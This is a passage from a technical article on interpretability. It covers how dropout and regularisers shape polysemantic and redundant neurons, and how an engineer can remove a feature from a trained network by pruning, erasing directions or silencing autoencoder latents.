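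*SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) presents a regulariser that comes closer to the overlap penalty. It adds a training cost for overlap between the representation of an important word and those of other words in the same text, and rewards overlap between words that the model's attention links. Chang, Deng and Chen tested it in a one-layer transformer that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked words by capacity, the share of a dimension that each word had to itself, and deleted the top 30 percent. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on short excerpts and by 27 on full reviews. In an ordinary transformer, the same procedure raised accuracy by 3 points on excerpts and lowered it by 4 on full reviews.

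So capacity corresponded better to a word's importance after training with SAFR. But about half of the improvement came from a layer that filters out unimportant words, since adding this layer without either overlap term gave drops of 9 and 14 points. The regulariser also has no effect on rotation, which involves no overlap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deleting a unit would do less damage to other features.

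An older approach, the softmax linear unit that Anthropic introduced in 2022, changed the activation function. It multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, which is greatest for the largest activations. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the first becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* says this discouraged superposition but hurt performance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, by contrast, say it increased the share of interpretable neurons without making the model worse at language.

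### Do monosemantic neurons hold networks back?

Some researchers want to do the opposite and inhibit monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) propose in *Learning from Emergence* that large models perform better partly because they have fewer such neurons. The researchers silenced French-specific neurons in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The damage was largely confined to French text in each model, but it was smaller in the larger models.

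This result is at least as good evidence of redundancy. If a larger model has more carriers for French, silencing one of them will do less damage, even if every carrier is monosemantic. The training method that Wang and colleagues propose doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it is meant to stop a neuron from serving only one feature and a feature from relying on only one neuron. They report good results on language, image and physics tasks, but any benefit could come from the extra carriers, which dropout also encourages.

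Their measure of monosemanticity has a similar problem. It divides the squared distance between a neuron's activation and its mean activation by the variance. A neuron that is on at strength 1 for 1 percent of inputs and otherwise off scores 0.99²/(0.01 × 0.99) = 99 when it is on, whether one feature accounts for all of those inputs or two unrelated features account for half each. The measure detects rare, strong activity, so inhibiting high-scoring neurons penalises sparsity regardless of how many features each neuron responds to.

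Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, checked the measure against neurons that a separate test had identified as specific to one feature. These neurons scored higher than randomly chosen ones. They also found that neurons stood out less for their best-matching feature as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This decline may partly reflect neurons responding to narrower features, since the features tested were broad categories such as natural languages and programming languages. For example, a neuron in a large model that responds only to French legal text would not stand out for French as a whole.

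*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) disputes both the trend and the recommendation. It finds no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size, and reports that a regulariser that decorrelates internal features improved human-preference training on three datasets. But decorrelation is also an indirect measure, because units that mix features through a rotation can still be uncorrelated. Decorrelating units would remove copies of a feature without necessarily separating the features mixed within each unit.

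The performance objection is strongest when features outnumber dimensions, because making every unit monosemantic would then force the network to drop useful features. When sharing is accidental, idle neurons could carry one of the features, so separating them should have little downside beyond the extra training. Lecomte and colleagues call for research that measures how much performance depends on polysemanticity. A clean test would vary the number of features per unit while holding constant the number of units that carry each feature. Neither Wang's experiments nor the decorrelation study does this.

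## Why dropout spreads features over many units

Dropout encourages a network to spread a feature over many units, which an L1 penalty discourages. If only one unit carries a feature, the network loses the whole feature whenever training switches that unit off. If ten units carry it equally, switching one off removes about a tenth of the signal. Dropout should therefore increase redundancy. Its effect on polysemanticity is harder to predict. Researchers have claimed both that dropout causes polysemanticity and that it reduces superposition, and these claims are compatible because they concern different counts.

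### The penalty hidden in dropout

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, calculated the effect exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. Hidden unit i has incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, so for an input x it adds uᵢ(vᵢ·x) to the output. Dropout multiplies the unit's output by 1/θ or 0, where θ is the probability of keeping the unit. This factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of

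λ = (1 − θ)/θ

Since the mean is 1, dropout leaves the average output unchanged and only adds noise. The noise from different units is independent, so the variances add up. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the average of (vᵢ·x)² is ‖vᵢ‖², and therefore

average loss with dropout = loss without dropout + λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

At a dropout rate of 10 percent, λ is about 0.11. At 50 percent, it is 1.

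Because the penalty squares each unit's product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, it is lowest for a given total when the products are equal. Two units with products of 1 and 0 have a penalty of λ, while two units with products of ½ each have a penalty of λ/2. Mianjy and colleagues prove that the product is the same for every hidden unit at any global optimum. They also prove that for any network of this kind, there is another that computes the same function with equal products. If the network uses the same weights to write and to read, the weight vectors themselves have equal lengths at every local optimum, however low the dropout rate.

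In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, training with dropout quickly made the products equal, and higher dropout rates made this happen faster.

### What the codes cost under dropout

To apply the formula to the four-unit layer, suppose that a and b vary independently with variance 1, and that a linear readout recovers each feature using the same weights that wrote it. Each unit's incoming weights then equal its outgoing weights, and both are the entries of A and B for that unit.

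| Code | Carriers per feature | Units' contributions to the sum | Dropout penalty | L1 penalty per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2λ | 1 |
| Copied | 2 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | λ | 1.41 |
| Mixed | 4 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | λ | 2 |

The one-to-one code has the lowest L1 penalty and the highest dropout penalty. The copied and mixed codes have the same dropout penalty, although features in the mixed code have twice as many carriers, because losing a unit in the mixed code removes less of each feature but affects both. Switching off unit 1 in the copied code removes half of A and none of B, a squared error of ¼. In the mixed code, it removes a quarter of A and a quarter of B, and a quarter of each leaks into the reading of the other. These four squared errors of 1/16 also add up to ¼.

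A feature with k exclusive copies has a penalty of λ/k. If n equally strong features occupy m units, the lowest possible total penalty is λn²/m, and giving each feature m/n exclusive copies achieves this. Copying features therefore lowers the dropout penalty until the layer is full. After that, spreading the features further doesn't lower it, and neither does undoing a rotation that has already mixed them.

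This indifference depends on the units dividing evenly among the features. With three units for two features, a monosemantic code has to give two units to one feature and one to the other, for a total penalty of 1.5λ. A mixed code can use all three units equally. If A is at (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and B is at (0, 0.71, −0.71), the directions are still at right angles, but two of the three units carry both features and the penalty is 1.33λ, the lowest possible. Features of unequal strength create the same problem, because the best number of copies is proportional to a feature's strength and is rarely a whole number. Even in this linear model, dropout often slightly favours polysemantic units, though the advantage shrinks as the number of units per feature grows.

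### Sharing units to gain carriers

The formula doesn't cover the shared code, which needs a ReLU to tell A from B, but we can calculate the noise directly. When only A is present, at strength 1, all of its signal passes through unit 1, so dropout adds noise with variance λ. The one-to-one code has the same noise, so dropout doesn't push the network to move B to an idle unit of its own.

Spreading the shared code over the whole layer does reduce the noise. If A is at (½, ½, ½, ½) and B is at (−½, −½, −½, −½), all four units carry a feature when it is present alone, and the noise variance is λ/4, compared with λ/2 in the copied code. As before, the ReLU blocks the crosstalk, but the features cancel when both are present.

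Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the other. The spread-out shared code then has a lower average error than the copied code if

p < λ/(4 − λ)

Dropout can favour putting two rare features, A and B, on the same units even though the layer has room to separate them. At a dropout rate of 10 percent, this can happen for features that occur in fewer than about 3 percent of inputs, and at 50 percent, for features that occur in fewer than a third. If A and B share units, erasing A's direction would erase B as well, as in the original shared code.

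This comparison covers only two fixed codes, and training may produce neither. The accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues found with noise gives the comparison some support. According to the summary in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), this sharing begins early in training.

### Codes that survive erasure

Marshall and Kirchner reach a similar conclusion from information theory. Suppose a layer can transmit an amount of information C, and dropout erases a fraction D of its neurons. If the layer uses all of its capacity, with nothing to spare, it loses a fraction D of the message. The next layer loses a fraction D of the rest, and so on. After N layers with dropout, the network can still transmit

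C(1 − D)^N

If its layers use an error-correcting code, a network with capacity C and dropout rate D can transmit about C(1 − D), however many layers it has. With 10 percent dropout and 24 layers, about 8 percent of the capacity remains without error correction and 90 percent with it. With the code, each layer can reconstruct the whole message from the surviving neurons and write it out again, so the losses don't accumulate. This requires the message to be smaller than C, which leaves room for redundant information.

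The proof compares dropout with an erasure channel, in which a receiver gets each symbol either intact or as a visible blank. Dropout loses slightly more information, because a zero might be a neuron's real output, but the difference is negligible if neurons have many possible values. The proof covers a single layer of independent neurons and shows only that a suitable code exists. To test whether training would find one, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input despite dropout. They estimated how much information each layer retained about the input and found no exponential decay across layers.

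They argue that such redundancy discourages monosemantic codes, and Gupta and colleagues repeat the argument in their account of dropout. But a code with copies of each monosemantic neuron is both redundant and monosemantic. The original argument considers a monosemantic code that gives each input a single neuron. That code fails under dropout because it has no copies, not because its neurons are monosemantic.

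A better argument for mixing is that copying wastes units. At a dropout rate of 10 percent, three copies of a feature all disappear together only once in a thousand steps, but two thirds of the units are spares. Mixed codes can protect features with fewer units. If three units hold a, b and a + b, the last of which is polysemantic, any two of them are enough to determine both features. Copying needs four units for the same guarantee. Mixing can therefore help a network that is short of units, provided that later layers can detect which unit is missing and change how they calculate a and b. The linear network can't do this, which is why its penalty shows no such advantage.

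Marshall and Kirchner's experiments concern redundancy. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct images at several dropout rates, then examined the eigenvalues of each layer's covariance matrix. The kth largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to k^α, where a lower α means a steeper decline. With α = −1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = −2 it is a hundredth. Higher dropout rates generally gave a lower α. In the middle and late layers, the eigenvalues also departed from this pattern and began to fall in a step, especially at higher dropout rates. An error-correcting code should produce such a step, because the message fills some dimensions and leaves the rest almost empty. The observed step was less sharp than a linear code would produce, and Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the code.

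A steep decline in the eigenvalues doesn't show that neurons became more polysemantic, since the copied and mixed codes have the same eigenvalues. It doesn't prove that more units carry each feature either, because the eigenvalues would also fall more steeply if the network represented fewer features or represented the weaker ones less strongly.

### Fewer features, each with more carriers

The linear theory predicts that dropout eliminates weak features. The optimal network represents every feature a little too weakly, and it omits those whose strength falls below a threshold. Take a feature of strength 1 and a weaker one of strength s in a layer of m units. Minimising the loss plus the dropout penalty shows that the weaker feature survives only if

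s > λ/(m + λ)

At a dropout rate of 50 percent, the threshold falls from 0.2 with four units to 0.06 with sixteen. A wider layer can retain weaker features because it can spread each one over more units.

Bereska and colleagues found a similar pattern in small nonlinear networks. To estimate how many features a layer represents, they train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

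F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four equally active latents give F = 4, while four with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 indicates more features than neurons. If A and B are equally active and the autoencoder finds both directions, F is 2 for all four codes in the running example, so the measure doesn't change with copying or mixing.

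They trained networks with 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden neurons on three tasks that each involve deciding whether a set of four bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 90 percent. The number of effective features fell steadily as the rate rose, by up to 50 percent. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and weaker in wide ones.

Bereska and colleagues propose that each feature occupies more neurons under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. The difference between narrow and wide networks fits this explanation, but the researchers call their findings preliminary, and the redundancy is inferred. Accuracy also fell along with the number of features. At a dropout rate of 90 percent, a layer of 16 neurons has fewer than two active on average at each training step, and a network that can no longer do all three tasks needs fewer features. F can also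 fall even if no feature is lost. If two latents have activities of 1 and 0.5, F is 1.89. Subtracting 0.3 from each, the kind of uniform weakening the linear theory predicts, reduces F to 1.70, although the network still represents both features.

Adversarial training, which disturbs a network with inputs altered to mislead it, can have the same effect. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), toy models trained this way had less superposition than ordinary ones and omitted more features at every level of feature sparsity tested. But Bereska and colleagues found that in image classifiers, adversarial training could double the number of effective features on tasks with two classes and reduce it by up to 60 percent on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Making a network robust seems to reduce its features mainly when it has little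 spare capacity.

Dropout could reduce superposition and increase polysemanticity at once. In a layer of m units, n·r = m·s, where n is the number of features, r is the number of units that carry each feature, and s is the number of features per unit. Dropout reduces n and increases r, so s, which equals n·r/m, can rise or fall. The figures below are invented and assume a layer of 64 neurons.

| Training | Features | Carriers per feature | Features per dimension | Features per neuron |
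|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 80 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Dropout with strong spreading | 40 | 12 | 0.63 | 7.5 |
| Dropout with mild spreading | 40 | 6 | 0.63 | 3.75 |

Halving the number of features halves the number of features per dimension, but the average neuron becomes more polysemantic only if the number of neurons carrying each feature more than doubles. We don't know whether this usually happens, because Marshall and Kirchner did not count features per neuron, and Bereska's group inferred the extra neurons per feature from the loss of features.

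Dropout may make a feature easier to remove by erasing its direction but harder to remove by deleting neurons. When a layer has fewer features, their directions can overlap less, so erasing one should do less damage to the others. But if more neurons carry each feature, an engineer has to delete more of them to remove it.

### Dropout in toy models

Dropout inhibited superposition in most informal experiments that added it to the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, in which a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, the model had two neurons for five equally sparse features. When the features were very sparse and there was no dropout, it represented all five, with directions that formed a regular pentagon. At a dropout rate of 40 percent, it represented at most four, in two pairs of opposite directions, each aligned with a neuron.

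Dropout reduced superposition but also made the model less accurate. The reduction wasn't just a sign of incomplete training, because a model without dropout, stopped when it was no more accurate than the dropout model, still had much more superposition. But in some cases where the features differed in importance and were often present, dropout slightly increased superposition, because it led the model to represent some less important features weakly instead of omitting them.

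The dropout rate determines how dropout affects the alignment of feature directions with the neuron axes. With two neurons and features present in 20 percent of inputs, low dropout rates turned the directions away from the axes, while rates above roughly 50 percent lined them up with the axes. The effect largely disappeared when features were common. Without dropout, the directions had no preferred orientation, so dropout can create a privileged basis in a layer that otherwise lacks one.

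The linear penalty can't explain either preference. With two equally strong features at right angles in two units, each unit adds λ to the penalty however we rotate the features' directions, so the total is always 2λ. The preferences must come from something the linear formula leaves out, such as the ReLU, the biases or the sparsity of the features. The opposite pairs are less surprising because they have the same layout as the shared code.

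Spreading a feature equally over four units instead of one reduces the variance of the noise from dropout to a quarter, because switching off one unit then removes only a quarter of the signal. Training on squared error would therefore favor several units, although a single unit might be better if the network needs an exact value. The probability that dropout leaves all k of a feature's units on is (1 − D)^k, where D is the dropout rate. At a rate of 10 percent, this is 90 percent for one unit and 66 percent for four. This difference has been suggested as a reason why dropout inhibits superposition, but it doesn't account for the smaller loss when each unit carries less of the signal. Crosstalk is a more plausible reason. Overlapping features depend on positive and negative terms from different neurons cancelling out, and the terms no longer cancel when one of those neurons is off.

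High dropout rates aligned features with neurons, which would help an engineer who deletes neurons. But those rates were far above the ones used in language models, and low rates reduced this alignment.

### Language models with and without dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on language models. It compares BERT and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained with and without dropout. The main comparison used a dropout rate of 10 percent for BERT and 30 percent for Pythia. Without dropout, the models predicted text better, Pythia was better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training was also worse than not using it. Dropout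 mainly prevents a network from memorising examples that it sees repeatedly, and a language model in ordinary pretraining sees most of its text only once.

They then tested whether dropout made facts in BERT harder to change. Each edit replaced the answer to a factual statement, and it counted as successful if the model gave the new answer when the statement was phrased differently. They made the edits with two methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small auxiliary network to turn a training gradient into a change in the model's weights. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activations along a few directions.

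MEND worked slightly better on the model trained without dropout. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with success rates between about 99.2 and 99.7 percent for both models. ReFT's results did not differ significantly between the two models. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to edit.

The results are compatible with that hypothesis but provide little support for it. Any extra copies hardly hindered MEND, since the difference was less than half a percentage point, perhaps because MEND can change many weights at once. We would expect the lack of a difference with ReFT if the copies were in the same layer, because changing a direction affects all the neurons that contribute to it, but we would also expect it if there were no extra copies. Liu and colleagues didn't delete neurons or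 count carriers. A better test would find the neurons that carry a fact in the same pairs of models, then compare removing them one at a time with removing them together. If dropout creates copies, the ratio of joint to single losses should be higher in the models trained with it.

The older models that Liu and colleagues list, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all used a dropout rate of 10 percent. The report on LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, doesn't mention dropout, and Liu and colleagues describe leaving it out as the trend in large-scale pretraining as of May 2025. A developer might use dropout without reporting it, so the omission is weaker evidence than direct confirmation. It also doesn't rule out dropout in fine-tuning, where a model often sees the same examples several times. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, even for the versions pretrained without it.

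Redundancy may have been modest even in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which was trained with dropout. Marshall and Kirchner found that α stayed above −1 in every layer, so the model's eigenvalues declined more slowly than those of their image networks with substantial dropout. This comparison is only suggestive, because text and images differ in many ways and there is no version of GPT-2 XL trained without dropout.

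If most large models now train without dropout, dropout can't be the main source of their redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, and wider networks contain more redundant units even when the training method stays the same. So an engineer can't assume that a model trained without dropout keeps each feature in only a few units. The engineer could instead tie each dropout mask to particular training examples, so that what the network learns from them stays in chosen units. Ordinary dropout spreads features across units because it draws its masks independently of the input, so every feature has to remain usable when any unit is dropped.

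## Removing a feature from a network already trained

An engineer who starts with a trained network can't choose how training arranged its features. If several units carry the target feature, the engineer has to treat all of them. If those units also carry other features, the engineer has to remove something smaller than a whole unit. Neither remedy can replace the other. In the three-unit example from the start, units 1 and 2 both carry French, and unit 2 also carries citations. Removing only French from unit 2 preserves its response to citations but leaves French in unit 1. Deleting both units also removes unit 2's response to citations.

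| Removal | French score on French text (needs more than 0.5) | Citation score on a citation (needs more than 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Silence units 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Finer cut on unit 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Silence unit 1, finer cut on unit 2 | 0 | 2 |

Silencing more units removes French but doesn't restore citations. The finer cut alone preserves citations but leaves French in unit 1. Only the method in the last row removes French and preserves citations.

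### Finding all the carriers

Pochinkov and Schoots rescore the remaining neurons after each round of deletions, partly in case backups have become active. In the language model OPT-1.3B, they compared this with ranking all the neurons once, in the intact model. Ranking once did slightly better at first, but the difference could have been due to chance. After many deletions, however, the model's accuracy on code began to rise as they deleted more of the neurons that the single ranking had linked to code. That ranking evidently no longer suited the damaged model, though this doesn't prove that backups were the reason.

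The search should cover every kind of component that might carry the feature, but widening it can harm other features. Pochinkov and Schoots measured selectivity by the largest gap, at any point in 50 rounds of pruning, between the accuracy lost on code and on general text. In OPT-1.3B, the gap was 59.6 points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons, which are single coordinates of a head's output. Deleting whole heads was even less selective. In a separate test with a more lenient measure of accuracy, the gap was 15.1 points for heads and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons. A head has dozens of coordinates, so deleting it probably removes many features at once. Pruning feed-forward and attention neurons together was slightly less effective than pruning only feed-forward neurons.

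Narrow targets seem to be easier to remove. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier, accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9 percent to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8 to 89.4 percent. To reduce toxic language in Llama 2 7B, they deleted 0.5 percent of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5 percent of its attention neurons. The share of toxic completions fell from 1.5 percent to zero, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 33.6 to 33.0. But after a second round of the same size, the MMLU score dropped to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second round deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations on which the whole model depends. The score they use to choose neurons compares a neuron's activity on two sets of text, so it doesn't measure how much the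 rest of the model depends on that neuron.

Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make features harder to remove selectively, because it should add redundancy. But they could remove code more selectively from OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were trained with dropout, than from Pythia, which was not. Redundancy is a much smaller obstacle when the engineer deletes the units that carry a feature jointly and scores the rest again. Extra copies then mainly increase the number of units to delete, while selectivity depends on what else those units carry. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specific to one task. The comparison is weak evidence for that, since these model families also differ in their training data and architecture.

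### What deleting every carrier costs other features

Suppose a layer has 100 units and each feature has r carriers, placed at random. An engineer deletes all r carriers of one feature. With five carriers per feature, the probability that another feature loses none of its own is

95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × 92/97 × 91/96 = 0.77

So the deletion affects 23 percent of the other features. Each carrier of the other features has a 5 percent chance of being deleted, so these features lose 5 percent of their carriers on average.

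| Carriers per feature | Chance that another feature loses a carrier | Average share of carriers lost | Average share lost by features that lose any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 67% | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 20% |

If each feature is carried by one unit, removing a feature's unit also destroys an average of one in every 100 other features. If each feature is carried by five units, removing all five weakens about 23 in every 100, usually only mildly.

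The damage in the second case depends on whether the carriers are shares or copies. If they are shares, the losses add up to the equivalent of five whole features, compared with one when each feature has a single carrier. If they are copies and a feature still works with any three of its five carriers, only about 0.06 percent of the other features fail. Redundancy therefore protects the other features, but it also means the engineer has to delete more units to remove the target.

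The two kinds of damage also need different tests. A retain set that covers 20 of the 100 other features has an 80 percent chance of missing the one feature that a deletion destroyed. The same set would probably reveal a mild loss spread over 23 features, if the test can detect a small decline.

If the target's carriers are copies, deleting only some of them is a poor compromise. Deleting four of the five causes, on average, four fifths of the loss to other features that deleting all five would, and leaves the target fully usable. In a real network, the damage will also be uneven, because related features probably share carriers more often than they would if placed at random.

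### Retraining as a test of removal

A feature that seems gone may come back after further training. Pochinkov and Schoots think pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than methods that only hide it, but they did not test this by retraining because of the cost.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed the feature for place names from small language models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words. They then pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and trained the models on the labelling task again. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, had an F1 score of 0.937 before pruning and 0.034 after it. (F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are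 correct, and 1 is perfect.) Two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915.

After retraining, the neurons that responded to place names were often in different layers than before. The last layer's share of the neurons most closely associated with place names fell from 22 to 9 percent, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 percent. An engineer who searched only the original layers could miss much of the relearned feature.

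Some neurons also became more polysemantic. Before pruning, one neuron in layer 5 responded most strongly to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight passes through the data, its top words still included "Bronze" and "Egyptian", but also "Maltese" and "Malaysian". More sharing is likely because n·r = m·s. If pruning halves the number of units, m, and retraining restores the features and their number of carriers, each remaining unit has to carry twice as many features as before. Relearning can thus replace redundancy with polysemanticity, which makes a second removal more damaging than the first.

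This experiment doesn't establish that the pruned model still held knowledge of place names, because it could have learned them afresh from the labelled place names in the retraining data. The pruning was also far from selective. In DistilBERT, the F1 score for all names fell by 96 percent, about as much as the score for place names alone. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, pruning the top-ranked half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The top-ranked neurons in this model evidently weren't the ones its performance depended on most.

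A better test would compare the pruned model with a similar model that never learned the feature. If the pruned model regains the ability in 100 training steps and the other needs 1,000, something useful survived the pruning. Factual knowledge allows a stricter test. The engineer removes a set of facts unrelated to each other, retrains the model on half of them and tests it on the other half. Since the retraining data doesn't contain the tested facts, any recovery has to come from knowledge that the removal left behind.

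### Erasing a direction

Direction-level removal is the most direct remedy for features that share units because of rotation. If d is the target feature's direction and has length 1, the engineer replaces the layer's state h with

h − (h·d)d

In the mixed code, A has direction d_A = (½, ½, ½, ½) and B has direction d_B = (½, −½, ½, −½). The state is h = a·d_A + b·d_B. The directions are at right angles and have length 1, so h·d_A equals a, and erasing A's direction leaves b·d_B. For example, if both features have strength 1, the activations change from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (½, −½, ½, −½). This removes A and leaves the reading of B at 1.

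Erasing a direction also deals with some forms of redundancy. In the copied code, A is at (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), so one erasure removes it from both carriers. This is why Oskin could find a large effect when erasing a direction, even though silencing a single carrier had done almost nothing. In a transformer's residual stream, the engineer can make the erasure permanent by removing the component along d from the outgoing weights and biases of every module that writes to the stream, in all layers, since a later layer might otherwise write the feature back.

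Erasing one direction isn't enough to remove a feature if the units that carry it respond to different cases. Suppose two units have activations (1, 0) on formal French and (0, 1) on informal French. Their average lies along (0.71, 0.71). Erasing that direction leaves (½, −½) for formal French and (−½, ½) for informal French, so later layers can still detect both. Removing the feature requires erasing both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which here leaves nothing in the two units.

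Changing the axes doesn't help unless the new axes line up with the features. Pochinkov and Schoots replaced the neuron axes inside attention heads with axes from a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. Pruning along these axes was no more selective than pruning neurons. The decomposition uses only the weights, so there is no particular reason to expect its axes to separate code from other text.

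Superposition limits how selective any erasure can be, because some features' directions are not orthogonal. If another feature's direction e also has length 1, erasing d removes (d·e)² of e's squared length. For three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two directions is −½, so erasing feature 1 removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two.

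The damage is worse when features 2 and 3 occur together. Their sum is the exact opposite of feature 1's direction, so erasing that direction leaves nothing, and the reading of each falls from ½ to 0. A retain set in which the two features never appear together wouldn't reveal this.

Overlap between two directions doesn't always force such a loss. The engineer can measure the target along one direction and subtract it along another:

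h − (h·w)d_A, where w·d_A = 1 and w·d_B = 0

In the three-unit example, d_A is (1, 1, 0) for French and d_B is (0, 1, 1) for citations. The vector w = (1, 0, 0) meets both conditions, so the engineer subtracts unit 1's activation from both unit 1 and unit 2. French text then produces (0, 0, 0), and a citation still produces (0, 1, 1). Ordinary erasure would turn the citation into (−½, ½, 1), whose score of 1.5 just fails the test.

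This method requires knowing the directions of the features to protect. It also fails when there are more features than dimensions. In the 120-degree example, feature 1 is minus the sum of features 2 and 3, so any w that gives zero for features 2 and 3 also gives zero for feature 1.

Even then, the engineer can reduce the damage by intervening only when the target feature seems to be present. When feature 2 is active alone, the reading along feature 1's direction is −½, so erasing feature 1 only when its reading is positive leaves feature 2 intact.

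### Silencing a unit only on some inputs

The same idea works for single neurons. *PURE*, by Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, splits a polysemantic neuron according to the circuit of earlier neurons that activates it. The method starts with the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each image, it calculates how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying that neuron's activation by the effect that a small change in the activation would have on the polysemantic neuron. It then groups images with similar contributions and treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

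Suppose a neuron's activation is 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ detects hairy dogs and x₂ detects mazes. A picture of a dog gives contributions of (3, 0) and a picture of a maze gives (0, 2), so they fall into different clusters. To remove the dog feature, an engineer could silence the neuron on inputs whose contributions are closer to the dog cluster than to the maze cluster. In this simple case, the engineer could also make the removal permanent by deleting the connection from x₁.

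Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the clusters were easier to interpret, and left uses such as correcting a model to future work. They used a separate vision model to measure how alike the images in each cluster were. In ResNet image classifiers, the images were more alike than when they clustered the layer's activations. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the method splits a monosemantic neuron as readily as a polysemantic one. A picture of a dog in a maze is assigned to only one cluster, so silencing that virtual neuron removes both features or neither.

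In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that a neuron's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. Whether their method, NeuronLens, intervenes on a neuron depends only on that neuron's own activation, which must be within a chosen number of standard deviations of the target concept's mean. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the chosen number is 2.5, the range runs from 1 to 3. Activations for a second concept with the same standard deviation would fall in this range only 0.6 percent of the time if their mean were 4, but half the time if it were 3.

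In experiments, restricting the intervention to the target concept's range of activations reduced damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with silencing the whole neuron, and by up to 14 points in a Llama model. However, the datasets gave each text a single label, such as business or sport. If two concepts occur together and their contributions to the neuron add up, contributions of 2 and 4 produce an activation of 6, which is outside the target's range, so the intervention doesn't remove the target. The method may therefore work less well for features that can occur in any combination, as they usually can in ordinary text.

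Both methods treat one neuron at a time, so they address polysemanticity but not redundancy. An engineer still has to apply them to every neuron that carries the feature.

### Removing autoencoder latents

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are usually less mixed than neurons, but switching to them isn't enough on its own. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in the language model Gemma-2-2B. About 38 percent of the neurons in these groups were common to all four parts of speech. With an autoencoder of about 16,000 latents, 18 percent of the latents in these groups were.

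They then scored each removal by the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the others, and calculated the same difference for the model's confidence. Silencing whole latents beat silencing whole neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, no better than chance. A partial method called APP did better on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40. APP estimates the probability that an activation comes from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. If an activation of 4 is three times as likely under the target concept as under the only alternative, that probability is ¾, and APP reduces the activation to 1. So the latents separated concepts better than the neurons did, but removing whole units made no use of this.

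Latents can also be redundant. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a study of more than 600 autoencoders, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked latents by *dominance*, their average share of the total activity. They tested how well a short description captured a latent by having a language model use it to order three pieces of text by the latent's activation. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 percent on average and the rest 64.1 percent, while guessing would score about 17 percent. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and two of the seven types of autoencoder did not show it. A low score suggests that a latent mixes several concepts, although a single complicated concept would also be hard to describe.

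The difference in redundancy was larger. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. An engineer who ranks latents by activity is most likely to choose these dominant ones.

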